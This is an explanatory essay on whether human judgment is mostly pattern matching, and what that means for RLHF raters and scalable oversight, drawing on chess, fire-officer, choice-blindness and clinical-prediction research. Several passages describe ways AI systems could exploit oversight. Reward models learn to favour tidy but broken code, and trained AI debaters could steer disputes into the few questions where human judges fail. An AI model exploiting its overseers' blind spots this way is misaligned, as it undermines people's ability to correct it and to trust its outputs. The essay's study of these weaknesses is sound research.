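# Deflationary accounts of human cognition and their consequences for judging AI alignment claims

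## What is being claimed about human thinking, and where does AI alignment depend on it?

A deflationary account of cognition explains a mental ability by simpler processes than people usually suppose, such as recognizing stored patterns. On such an account, a doctor's diagnosis may owe more to having seen many similar patients than to working through the possible causes. These accounts matter for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want, because developers rely on human judgment to train these systems, check them and decide what they should aim at. Human judgment also underlies most alignment claims, which are statements that a system has acceptable goals or will behave as intended, including when nobody is checking.

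Suppose a rater has ten minutes to compare two pieces of code that an AI system has written for the same task, and cannot run either. One is tidy, with a comment on every step and a confident explanation, and the other is messy. The rater picks the tidy one, which crashes on the first unusual input, while the messy one would have worked. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives a similar example, in which judges cannot tell from reading code whether it will execute. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI tool that assesses teaching videos, even experts caught only 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted.

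The rater may have made this mistake for lack of information, if nobody could have known better without running the code. Or the rater may have treated tidiness as a sign of quality, and would have done so even with an extra hour. Deflationary accounts are about the second possibility, and they vary widely in how strong they are.

### Three claims, from modest to radical

The modest claim, called the recognition claim here, is that expert skill consists mostly of recognizing a familiar pattern and giving the response learned from experience. For example, a radiologist looks at a film and sees a fracture. On this view, deliberate reasoning plays a small part, perhaps in checking the first idea that comes up. Psychologists have good evidence for a version of this claim in chess and some other fields.

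The simple-rule claim is bolder. It holds that adding up a few of the facts available to an expert, each with a fixed weight, will reproduce most of the expert's decisions. The claim is only about the decisions and leaves open how the expert reaches them. An admissions tutor may agonize over every applicant and still nearly always make the decision that grades and test scores alone would have produced.

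The radical claim is that no stable beliefs or preferences lie behind what people say. Asked for an opinion, a person assembles one from whatever the question brings to mind, then mistakes it for one they already held. This view, which might be called the improvisation claim, has a long history in survey research. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies a qualified form of it to the people who rate AI outputs. The paper describes a rater in one dataset who scored an identical exchange, a "Hello" and a stock friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, a rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to an equivalent request in different technical wording.

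*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment in which fifty people chose the better of two AI responses. On some trials, the experimenters afterwards treated the rejected response as the chosen one, and participants detected only 9% of the 200 swaps. This is weaker evidence for the improvisation claim than it first appears, because somebody who barely cares which of two unfamiliar paragraphs is better has little reason to remember which one they picked, and may still have firm preferences about other things. The reactor case is also extreme. Across the prompt pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, about 71% of raters' paired scores fell within 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale, and the researchers accept that some preferences are genuine. So far, the improvisation claim looks true of some judgments, particularly those about contested values or content that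 gives nobody a reason to prefer anything, but it would take much more evidence to show that it is true of minds in general.

The modest recognition claim, that experts don't reason their way to a verdict, does not imply the radical improvisation claim, that nothing underlies the verdict. A radiologist who spots a fracture in a second, and cannot say how, will call the same film a fracture next month and will order treatment based on it. Ghafouri and colleagues list the usual marks of a genuine preference: it lasts over time, survives rewording, predicts what the person does and fits with related attitudes. A judgment can have all four without any reasoning behind it.

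If anything, the claim that people think by matching patterns counts against the claim that their preferences are unstable, since well-learned patterns are among the steadier things in a person's head. Similarly, a simple rule can reproduce people's decisions only if those decisions have some regularity, although that regularity might be a sensitivity to wording. Extended reasoning doesn't guarantee stable preferences either, since people sometimes reason at length towards a preference they did not hold yesterday and will have dropped by tomorrow.

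### How a rating becomes part of an AI system

The main route from human judgment into AI behavior is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model to produce outputs that a learned predictor of human ratings scores highly. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps:

1. People rank alternative outputs from a model by some criterion, such as how harmful they are.
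2. Where several people have ranked the same outputs, developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority vote.
3. Developers use the rankings to build a reward model, which can score any output, including outputs that no person has seen.
4. They adjust the original model by reinforcement learning, a kind of automated trial and error, until it is more likely to produce outputs with high scores.

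The third step can spread the code rater's mistake beyond the one tidy program that rater preferred. If enough raters share the habit, the reward model will give high scores to tidiness in programs that nobody has looked at, and the fourth step will push the AI system towards writing tidy code.

Some newer methods train directly on the rankings, without a separate reward model. Others replace human raters with automated judges. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this shift, which developers have made partly to cut costs and partly because human raters often disagree on complex reasoning and coding. In one popular variant, constitutional AI, people write a set of principles and a language model applies them to outputs. Such methods still depend on human judgment to choose the principles and to decide whether the automated judge is any good.

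All of this assumes that somebody can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, addresses the case where nobody can. It defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The term also covers the methods that researchers hope will let a weaker judge reliably supervise a more capable system. UK AISI describes these methods as reducing harder problems to easier ones on which human judgment is dependable. An AI assistant might help the judge, or two AI systems might argue for opposing answers while the judge decides who has won, a method known as debate.

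This assumes that breaking a hard question down far enough yields questions people answer well. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that this holds where it is most needed. They say much of alignment research consists of tasks that have no clear criterion of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how far a laboratory test of an AI system's honesty bears on its behavior in the world. On such tasks, they argue, a reviewer's approval does not indicate that the work is correct.

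### Random and systematic error

How serious a problem fallible raters are depends largely on how their mistakes are distributed. Random errors vary from one judgment to the next, so they tend to cancel when averaged. Averaging does not remove systematic errors, because they go the same way whenever the same feature is present.

Suppose each rating equals the true quality of an output, plus a bias *b* that all the raters share, plus an individual random error with standard deviation *σ*. The average of *n* independent ratings then has an expected squared error of *b*² + *σ*²/*n*, so adding raters reduces the error from individual variation but not from the shared bias. If *b* is 10 points and *σ* is 20, a single rating is typically off by about 22 points, and the average of a hundred or a million ratings is off by about 10.

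A majority vote can be wrong more often than a single rater. If the worse of two answers has something attractive about it, so that each rater independently has only a 40% chance of picking the better one, a majority of 101 raters will pick the better answer about 2% of the time. With a 60% chance for each rater, the majority would pick it about 98% of the time.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, makes the same distinction for oversight methods. It treats the human judge as a function that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers. An oversight procedure can overcome noise by querying this function enough times, but it has to find different questions when the answers are systematically wrong. The post also raises the worry that even if a person is right on 99% of the questions people normally face,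 trained AI debaters might steer nearly every dispute into the remaining 1%.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters in their harm dataset scored content about 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half did. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Developers often treat inconsistency in ratings as random error, but these results make it unsafe to assume that it averages out. Nobody knows yet whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would be better.

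### Evidence, target and authority

So far, "human judgment" has meant several things. When the rater picks the tidy program, that choice might be evidence about whether the code is good. It might be part of the alignment target, meaning whatever the system's behavior is supposed to match. Or it might be an exercise of authority, a decision that counts because of who made it.

Coyne similarly distinguishes three roles for raters, who may extend the designers' own judgments, supply independent evidence, or act with authority as representatives of the public. OpenAI said openly that its 2022 InstructGPT work was aligning the model to the researchers' preferences, and it counted agreement with those researchers in a rater's favor. In work from the same year, Anthropic mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Many rating instructions don't make clear whose standard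 applies, and Coyne suspects that this explains some of the disagreement among raters.

For alignment as a whole, the division needs to be a little wider than one about raters. Human judgment serves as evidence when it concerns a fact that people could get wrong, such as whether code runs. An experimenter can then measure the judge against ground truth, the correct answer known independently of the judge. Human judgment serves as target when an output is good because people approve of it, or would approve of it after reflection. Since there is then no outside fact to get wrong, a judgment is an error only if it doesn't fit the person's other or more considered judgments. Authority, in the wider sense, is the standing to correct an AI system or shut it down. People can have this standing even when their reasons are poor, just as a surgeon must respect a patient's poorly reasoned refusal of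 an operation.

The recognition claim mainly casts doubt on human judgment as evidence, and only in some cases. Raters learned to associate tidy code with working code because careful programmers tend to produce both. An AI system can write tidy code that doesn't work, and raters who rely on that association will misjudge it. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems that do research to make errors unlike human ones, which reviewers will miss. The claim has less effect on human preferences as the target of alignment, because someone who registers a dislike in half a second still has that preference.

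Where the simple-rule claim holds, the evidence is weakened in a different way. A reward model can easily predict a rater who in effect follows a rule with four inputs, but that rater's judgments give no information about a fifth factor that matters, so training on them will do nothing to protect it. An expert's approval is also weaker evidence if a formula would have approved the same things.

If people improvise a preference only when asked about it, alignment has no existing preference to target, and a system trained to match the answer is matching the way the question was asked. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, takes the milder position that values exist but are hidden, depend on context and change over time. Alignment would then still have a target, but one that is hard to hit. The improvisation claim weakens evidence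 about values more than evidence about plain facts, because a person with no settled views on what counts as harmful can still run a program and see it crash.

None of the three claims undermines human authority over AI in principle, because that authority never depended on being right every time. In practice, however, someone has to notice when a system needs to be stopped. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) identifies complacency around automation and the shortcuts people take under mental overload as obstacles to supervising AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Steering a system well takes good judgment at every step, whereas halting it by mistake often only causes a delay.

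### The human side as a research problem

Irving and Askell (2019) made that last point early, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, arguing that inaction is usually available as a safe fallback in the long run, though not to a driver whose brakes have failed. Their main purpose was to persuade a field made up mostly of machine-learning researchers that many of its open questions were about people. They expected direct answers to questions about values to go wrong because people are biased, lack specialist knowledge and have limited computational ability, and because what counts as correct sometimes depends on the community. They also foresaw a problem much like the tidy code, in which advanced systems might give plausible answers that are wrong in ways that are hard to see, without any intention to deceive.

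They suggested aiming for reflective equilibrium, a term from philosophy for the judgments people would reach once they had corrected their biases and had all the knowledge and time they needed. They added that it is unclear whether the notion is well defined for actual human beings. It probably would not be well defined if the improvisation claim were true without exception.

Irving and Askell proposed running the experiments with people in every role instead of waiting for better AI. Two people would debate, one of them defending a falsehood, while a third judged. In an informal trial on a question from theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question, the honest debater never realized it, and the judge took the liar for the honest debater. Irving and Askell guessed that debate would improve the judgment of people above some threshold of ability and worsen the judgment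 of people below it. They did not know on which side of the threshold people fall, and they announced that OpenAI was hiring full-time social scientists to find out.

Irving is also among the authors of a 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute that takes the case further. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, observe that human judgments enter at every stage of alignment training, from curating data to overseeing systems at work, and that researchers have examined the psychology of those judgments remarkably little. They name five bottlenecks in human supervision:

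- Judgment is biased and shifts with context.
- Values are plural and contested.
- People have limited attention and can get through only so much material.
- They are limited in reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.
- They can verify only what their expertise covers.

Only the first of these is fully a deflationary point, though the fourth may partly be one. The others would remain even if every deflationary account were false. A supervisor who reasoned flawlessly from settled values would still run out of time, disagree with equally flawless supervisors who held different values, and be unable to check a proof in a branch of mathematics they had never studied.

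## How much of expert skill is pattern recognition?

The best evidence for the recognition claim comes from chess, where ratings measure skill precisely and an experimenter can control everything the player sees. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, and looked about as far ahead. But the masters considered good moves, while weaker players spent much of their time analyzing bad ones. Masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds.

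### Chunks and templates

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the memory test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each looked for five seconds at a position from the middle of a real game, with about 25 pieces, and then tried to rebuild it. On average the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions. The master's memory was evidently ordinary except for the kinds of arrangement that occur in chess.

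Chase and Simon explained this by chunks, familiar groups of pieces that a player remembers as single units. If short-term memory has room for about five items, a master who recalls twenty pieces must be fitting four or five into each item. To find the chunks, they filmed players copying a position that stayed in view. The players put down a few pieces, seldom more than two seconds apart, and then glanced back at the original. Chase and Simon treated the pieces placed after each glance as one chunk, and the timing in the memory test was similar. On their account, short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, and the label gives access to the details in long-term memory.

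In another nine positions, the master recognized the game in four, always within a second. Recognizing the game made almost no difference to accuracy, with 83% of pieces correct in those four positions and 79% in the other five. Remembering particular games therefore can't explain the master's accuracy.

Chase and Simon tested only three players, and one of their results did not hold up. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments, and the strongest players recalled random positions better than the weakest in all of them except Chase and Simon's. The advantage is small. An extra 400 points on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating, brings about one more correctly recalled piece on a random board and about five more on a board from a real game.

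This correction helps the chunk theory, because a random board will contain a few familiar groups by accident, and a player who knows more groups will spot more of them. A computer program that had learned chunks from real games showed the same effect. Theories on which experts remember a position through a high-level description, such as the name of the opening, have trouble explaining the result, because a random board has no opening. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found the same pattern outside chess. Experts did better on random material in 49 of 55 experiments, with an average correlation between skill and recall of 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished weak results. In computer programming, for example, more expert programmers remembered more of a program whose lines were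 in random order.

The original theory had problems. Its chunks held six or seven pieces at most, which seemed too small to explain how masters grasp a whole position. Giving players another task between seeing a board and recalling it also does surprisingly little harm, though it should have erased much of the position if they were holding it in short-term memory. Gobet and Simon therefore proposed templates, which are larger patterns with a fixed core and open slots. A template for a common opening might include the usual pawn formation, with slots for the pieces whose positions vary from game to game. A player can fill the slots within seconds, and the result goes into long-term memory. Gobet's *Expert Memory* compares four theories against the chess data and concludes that chunking fits most of the results and templates fit best. Gobet helped invent the template theory, but it makes precise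 predictions that researchers can test by simulation.

These findings concern memory for where pieces stand, not the choice of a move. Chase and Simon thought the two were closely connected, and that a master who talks of "seeing" the right move means it almost literally. But they described perception as producing good moves for further processing, and their experiments did not examine that processing.

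### Fireground commanders

The best-known early source of evidence about how experts make decisions is *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, a study for the US Army. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents they had handled. They identified 156 points at which the officer could have acted differently. The officers described very few hard choices, contrary to what the researchers had expected. In 127 cases the officer had recognized a familiar kind of situation and responded in the usual way. Fewer than 12% of cases showed any sign that the officer had compared options side by side.

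Klein and colleagues turned this into the recognition-primed decision model, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The commander notices cues, such as the color of the smoke or a spongy feel to the roof.
2. The cues fit a familiar type of situation, and with it come goals and expectations about what will happen next.
3. The typical action for that type of situation comes to mind, often with one or two others in reserve.
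4. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the action. If it works in imagination, the commander orders it. If not, the commander changes it or moves on to the next one.

The fourth step, mental simulation, involves more than pattern matching. In one incident a driver lay unconscious in a crashed car whose doors would not open, and the crew were shouting for the hydraulic cutters, the standard tool. The commander noticed that the crash had severed the roof supports. He imagined pushing the roof off and lifting the driver out, including the angle of the body and how to support the back. He went through this at least twice before giving the order, and the rescue worked. He could recognize a trapped driver from past experience, but to judge whether the plan would work he had to combine facts about this roof and this driver.

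Simulation has its limits too. Another commander had to secure a semi-conscious woman who was hanging face down from the metal supports of a highway sign. He rejected the usual harness because it fastens from the front, and turning her over would have been dangerous. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason, then thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind. This took him less than a minute. But the belt was made for a sturdy person in a heavy coat, and she slipped through it and was caught by a crew on a ladder below. The commander realized only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists, an option he hadn't thought to simulate because ropes had gone out of fashion as rescue tools.

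Commanders relied on recognition much less when they met something new. One of the fires, at an oil pumping station, burned for almost a week and was beyond anything the local officers had dealt with. Only 10 of the 22 decisions there fitted a familiar type, compared with 117 of 134 in the other incidents. The officers discussed many of the remaining decisions for hours and eventually brought in consultants.

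These figures have several limitations. Some of the incidents had happened years earlier. The interviewers often had to suggest the alternatives themselves because the officers could not think of any, and the study did not formally check whether different researchers would classify a decision the same way. It also did not test whether the decisions were good, so other evidence is needed to judge how accurate experts are, including in comparison with simple formulas. In the study's favor, the interviewers asked about deliberation first and accepted recognition only when they could find nothing else. A harder problem is that an officer who had weighed two options without being aware of it would have reported no comparison.

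### Reasons made up afterwards

One officer in the study was spraying water on what looked like the source of a house fire. The water had little effect, and the house grew very hot and oddly quiet. He ordered everybody out, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire was in the basement. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect did not fit together. If so, he didn't accurately explain how he had reached an excellent decision.

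*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people often don't report changes in their own feelings and opinions. It reviews experiments in which psychologists changed people's behavior and also asked about their feelings. In one, people afraid of snakes looked at pictures of snakes while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat, which stayed calm. They then went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds without believing they were their own heartbeat, but they did not describe themselves as any less afraid. In another, Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions, which tends to shift opinions towards the essay. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, the people whose views had shifted said they had already held their new view.

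Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own behavior are usually choosing a cause that seems plausible, much as an onlooker would, rather than remembering a mental process. They get it right when the real cause is obvious. In the most famous example, from Nisbett and Wilson's own study, shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the far right, but didn't mention its position when they gave their reasons.

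Critics have disputed both the evidence and the conclusions people draw from it. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls the review selective and argues that participants may have been responding to hints about what the experimenters wanted. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite the stocking study against introspection misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper might, for instance, correctly report that the last pair felt softer without knowing why. Nisbett and Wilson's strongest claim, that even correct explanations owe nothing to introspection, also seems hard to test, since a lucky guess and a true observation can be worded identically. Their weaker claim, that people often don't know what influenced them, is much easier to defend.

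In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when the researchers counted people who said later that they had noticed. The similarity of the two faces made no significant difference. This effect, known as choice blindness, underlies the experiment with swapped AI responses described earlier. Researchers have since extended the finding to other decisions, and *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that the effect persists when experimenters allow for inattention and social pressure.

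Independent raters found the explanations of participants who missed the swap just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some participants praised a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had originally picked, such as a smile when the face in the picture they were holding was solemn. These participants, at least, had kept some of their original preference.

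People will sincerely defend choices they did not make. This does not show that their original choices were arbitrary. Testing that would take a different experiment, in which people chose again from the same pairs a week later. Likewise, a person's written reasons for rating an AI output may be a poor guide to what produced the rating, even when the rating is sound.

### Is the mind flat?

Nick Chater, a behavioral scientist who has worked on choice blindness, draws a much stronger conclusion. His book *The Mind Is Flat* (2018) begins with Tolstoy's Anna Karenina, who throws herself under a train. Readers can easily answer questions about her motives, although there are no facts about her beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater thinks that a real Anna who survived and answered the same questions would be making up an interpretation too. In his view nobody has ever been guided by inner beliefs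 or desires, and "the very idea of mental depth is an illusion."

In experiments, people give fluent explanations of their behavior even when the explanations cannot be true. They also contradict themselves when a question changes slightly, a point Chater stresses in a Nautilus interview, *This Man Says the Mind Has No Depths* (2018). Chater argues that neither should happen if people were looking up their answers in a store of beliefs and motives. He infers that they compose the answers on the spot, drawing on memories of what they have said and done before, much as judges decide new cases by looking at old ones.

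The argument is weakest where it moves from some answers being invented to all of them being invented, because a person who can invent a reason fluently may still have a real one on other occasions. Conscious Entities' *Flat thinking*, a review on a philosophy of mind blog, makes this objection and singles out an experiment that Chater uses. People who answered political questions with a US flag in the corner of the screen gave more Republican answers than people who saw no flag, and were still more likely to report voting Republican eight months later. The reviewer suspects that participants were guessing which answers the experimenter would like. But if the effect was real, it is odd evidence against stable views, because an influence that lasts eight months must have caused some lasting change in the people who saw the flag.

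Bekinschtein (2018), a Cambridge psychologist, raises a more general form of the problem in *The Mind Is Flat*, a review of Chater's book. The review points out that a person's decisions tend to be systematic, so something must be tilting them. This could be a memory, and a memory that regularly tilts decisions in one direction is close to what people mean by a desire. Blackmore and Troscianko (2018), in *Out with folk psychology, in with what?*, are much more sympathetic to Chater and happily give up the everyday picture of hidden motives. But they still find that "the depths creep right back in" once Chater starts to explain how past thoughts shape new ones.

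Simulations support the usual estimate that a chess master has about 50,000 chunks in memory. The master can't list them, took years to acquire them and sees the board differently because of them. The theory that makes expertise look most like pattern matching depends on this large amount of stored structure, whether or not it counts as depth.

Chater can reply that none of this structure consists of thoughts. He told Nautilus that unconscious brain processes completely determine conscious thought, but are no more thoughts than the workings of the liver are. That may be right, but then the disagreement is partly about what counts as a belief. Whether people's judgments will stay the same matters more to anyone relying on them, and Chater is fairly reassuring about this, since he says people try hard to stay in character.

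The evidence therefore supports the improvisation claim much better for the reasons people give than for the preferences behind them.

### Where recognition runs out

De Groot found that the amount of calculation did not distinguish his masters from his weaker players. All of them did some, so the finding does not show that calculation hardly matters in chess. He described grandmasters taking a favorite move and exploring its consequences further and further, which he called progressive deepening. Recognition may explain why that move was the favorite, but following it up means keeping track of positions that are not on the board and that the player may never have seen.

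Supporters of chunking accept that chess experts also look ahead. *Mental Imagery and Chunks* tests a computer model that combines stored patterns with a mind's eye. In the model, moving a piece in the mind's eye takes about an eighth of a second, and only one piece can move at a time. The results supported both assumptions. If they are right, looking ahead is slow and sequential, even for a player who recognizes everything on the board.

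Arithmetic is a clearer case. Most people recognize that seven times six is 42, but hardly anyone recognizes that 47 times 86 is 4,042. They have to work through the steps in order, keeping track of the intermediate results, and they can catch a mistake by doing the sum another way. The procedure is in a sense another learned pattern, but it works for numbers the person has never seen before, and that is most of what people mean by reasoning. Chater himself mentions going back to correct an error in a proof. Conscious Entities goes further and argues that his theory leaves no room for arithmetic, because it allows people to be conscious only of images and sounds. On this argument, seeing five dots doesn't help someone who doesn't already understand what five is.

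The evidence on transfer supports the recognition claim better. If chess mainly trained people to reason, masters ought to be good at other things as well. Gobet and Simon describe a 1927 study in which top masters did better than other people on memory tests that used chess material, but not on tests that didn't. Sala and Gobet (2017) concluded that researchers should stop looking for training that improves thinking in general. Bigand and Tillmann (2022) dispute this for music. They reanalyzed the data from a later Sala and Gobet study and found that the study had underestimated the benefits. In any case, poor transfer doesn't show that experts never reason, since someone who reasons very well about chess may lack the knowledge to reason about medicine.

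What people can do also differs from what they usually bother to do. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Sarah Constantin (2019) described reading samples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They all looked normal on a quick skim, but a careful reading revealed absurdities. In one, a species of four-horned unicorn was named after its single distinctive horn; in another, the morning mist cleared as day turned to dusk; in a third, the size of a human brain was given as one and a half cubic centimeters. Constantin noticed the absurdities in an interesting passage on Spanish history but none in an uninteresting one on video games.

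The title makes this sound like a claim about intelligence, but it is really one about attention, since the same reader missed the nonsense when skimming and saw it when concentrating. It is also one person's account of samples that OpenAI had selected. And it doesn't explain everything, because a few of Constantin's acquaintances could find nothing wrong even when asked to look. Constantin quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says most students learn which words go together and then fail exam questions where those associations point to the wrong answer. More concentration during the exam would probably not save them. (It is a separate question whether any of this excuses language models for imitating.)

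There is good evidence that an expert's first idea comes from pattern recognition, at least in fields where similar situations keep coming up. Recognition is much less convincing as an explanation of everything experts do, since they can also imagine, calculate and check. Whether they do so depends on having time and on something prompting them. The officer in the burning house had a prompt, because the heat and the quiet did not fit. A reviewer skimming tidy code from an AI system may have nothing to prompt them to stop and work through what the code does.

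## When is expert judgment accurate?

Klein's interviews with fire officers revealed how experienced people make decisions, but not how often those decisions were right. To measure accuracy, researchers need a field where the correct answer eventually becomes known. They also need something to compare the experts with, and since the 1950s psychologists have often used a formula. The expert and the formula both start from facts about a patient or job applicant, and researchers see which predicts better.

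### Experts against formulas

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, reviewed about 20 of these comparisons in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Most of the experts were clinical psychologists predicting outcomes such as academic success or violence. The formulas used only some of the facts that the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every case, as Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Meehl partly blamed systematic errors, such as ignoring how common an outcome is. If only one patient in fifty becomes violent, a clinician should start from that low rate and raise the estimate after an alarming interview, but clinicians tended to forget the low rate.

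Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), analyzed 136 studies of human health and behavior and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Kahneman and Klein counted 63 studies in which the formulas did better, 8 in which the experts did better, and 65 that showed no difference. So experts often match a formula but rarely beat one. If the formula is much cheaper, it is preferable even when the two are equally accurate.

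The gap is larger in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 17 studies of employers and universities. It measured accuracy by correlation, where 0 means predictions have no relation to outcomes and 1 means a perfect match. For job performance, formulas reached 0.44 and experts 0.28, although the experts often knew more about the applicants. For academic outcomes other than grades, such as completing a degree, formulas reached 0.47 and experts 0.46. But the experts' figure comes from only 161 students, and it would fall to about 0.38 without one study of 38 students in which faculty members did unusually well.

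People still have to decide what goes into the formula. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), argued that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors scored several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings were virtually unrelated to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the doctors' own feature scores did predict survival, so the doctors had picked up useful information but failed to use it in their overall ratings. Dawes compared this ability to recognize what matters to a chess master's ability to recognize good moves.

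### Man versus model of man

Researchers usually fit a formula using past cases for which they know the right answers. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether a formula could improve on an expert even without those answers. Goldberg used data from 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic. All the patients had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, but the psychologists saw only a profile of each patient's 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Meehl had chosen this task because clinicians believed the diagnosis depended on the shape of the whole profile. If so, simply adding up the scores should work badly.

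For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the 11 weights that best reproduced that person's own ratings, without using the true diagnoses. He then used each set of weights as a model to rate the patients. The typical model's ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the true diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist's. The gain was small, but 86% of the models were more accurate than the psychologists they were based on. When Goldberg calculated the weights from a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, 79% of the models were still more accurate.

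An equation from a theory called the lens model explains how a copy can be better than the original. The theory pictures a judge looking at the outcome through a set of clues, here the 11 scores:

*r* = *G* · *Rₑ* · *Rₛ* + *C* · √(1 − *Rₑ*²) · √(1 − *Rₛ*²)

- *r* is the judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between the judgments and the truth.
- *Rₑ* is how predictable the outcome is. It is the correlation between the truth and the best possible weighted sum of the clues.
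- *Rₛ* is how predictable the judge is. It is the correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum that best imitates them. Researchers usually treat it as a measure of consistency.
- *G* is the correlation between those two weighted sums. A low *G* means that the judge gives the clues the wrong weights.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge picks up something real that a weighted sum misses, such as a telling combination of two scores.

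For the typical psychologist in Goldberg's data, *G* was 0.68, *Rₑ* was 0.46, *Rₛ* was 0.77 and *C* was 0.08. The equation then gives:

0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 + 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 ≈ 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.29

Goldberg reports 0.28, which differs slightly because the inputs are rounded averages across 29 people. The model applies the same weights to every patient, so its *Rₛ* is 1. The first term rises to 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31, and the second disappears. The model is slightly more accurate overall because it gains about 0.07 from consistency and loses a little under 0.05 of genuine insight by ignoring everything except the weighted sum.

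The model leaves *G* unchanged. With the right weights, the same 11 scores would have given an accuracy of 0.46, which is 0.18 better than the typical psychologist, and the model closes only 0.03 of that gap. Most of the remaining gap is systematic error. The psychologist relied too much on some scores and too little on others, and the model copies those weights exactly. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by Cronbach and Gleser that a model will reproduce any misconception its judges share.

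Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings had a similar effect. It raised *Rₛ* to 0.89 and accuracy to 0.35, but *G* rose only from 0.68 to 0.72, as one would expect if the psychologists shared many of their mistakes. The averaged ratings were also slightly more accurate than the model of those ratings, which scored 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the model could improve accuracy very little, and it still left out the psychologists' insight.

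These figures also support the simple-rule claim that a fixed weighted sum will reproduce most of an expert's decisions. An *Rₛ* of 0.77 means the sum accounts for about 59% of the variation in a psychologist's ratings. Goldberg adds that in many earlier studies such sums predicted judgments about as well as the judges' reliability allowed. Much of the remaining variation may therefore be noise.

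But this doesn't show that the psychologists were adding up scores in their heads. Dawes describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which the correct value of an ellipse came from multiplying its size, shape and grayness in pairs. An equally weighted sum of the three still correlated at 0.97 with the correct values. A sum can imitate many complicated rules, provided that increasing any one clue always moves the answer in the same direction.

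Goldberg's result has held up fairly well. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, collected 35 studies of this kind and found the models more accurate overall. Some judges beat their models. Insurance managers were better by 0.08 at predicting which salesmen would succeed. Clinicians in one study were better by about 0.15 at estimating people's IQ from inkblot tests, but in another inkblot study the model was slightly better.

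Dawes knew of one published exception, in which bank loan officers' bankruptcy predictions were right for 74% of firms, against 72% for their models. When Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios and reanalyzed the data, most of the models were more accurate than the officers. Simply comparing each firm's assets with its liabilities was right 80% of the time.

### Random weights

Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan had also replaced the judges' weights with random ones, after making sure each clue counted in the right direction. On Goldberg's patients, random weights achieved an average accuracy of 0.30, almost the same as models of the psychologists. The psychologists' weights apparently contained little useful information beyond which scores pointed towards psychosis.

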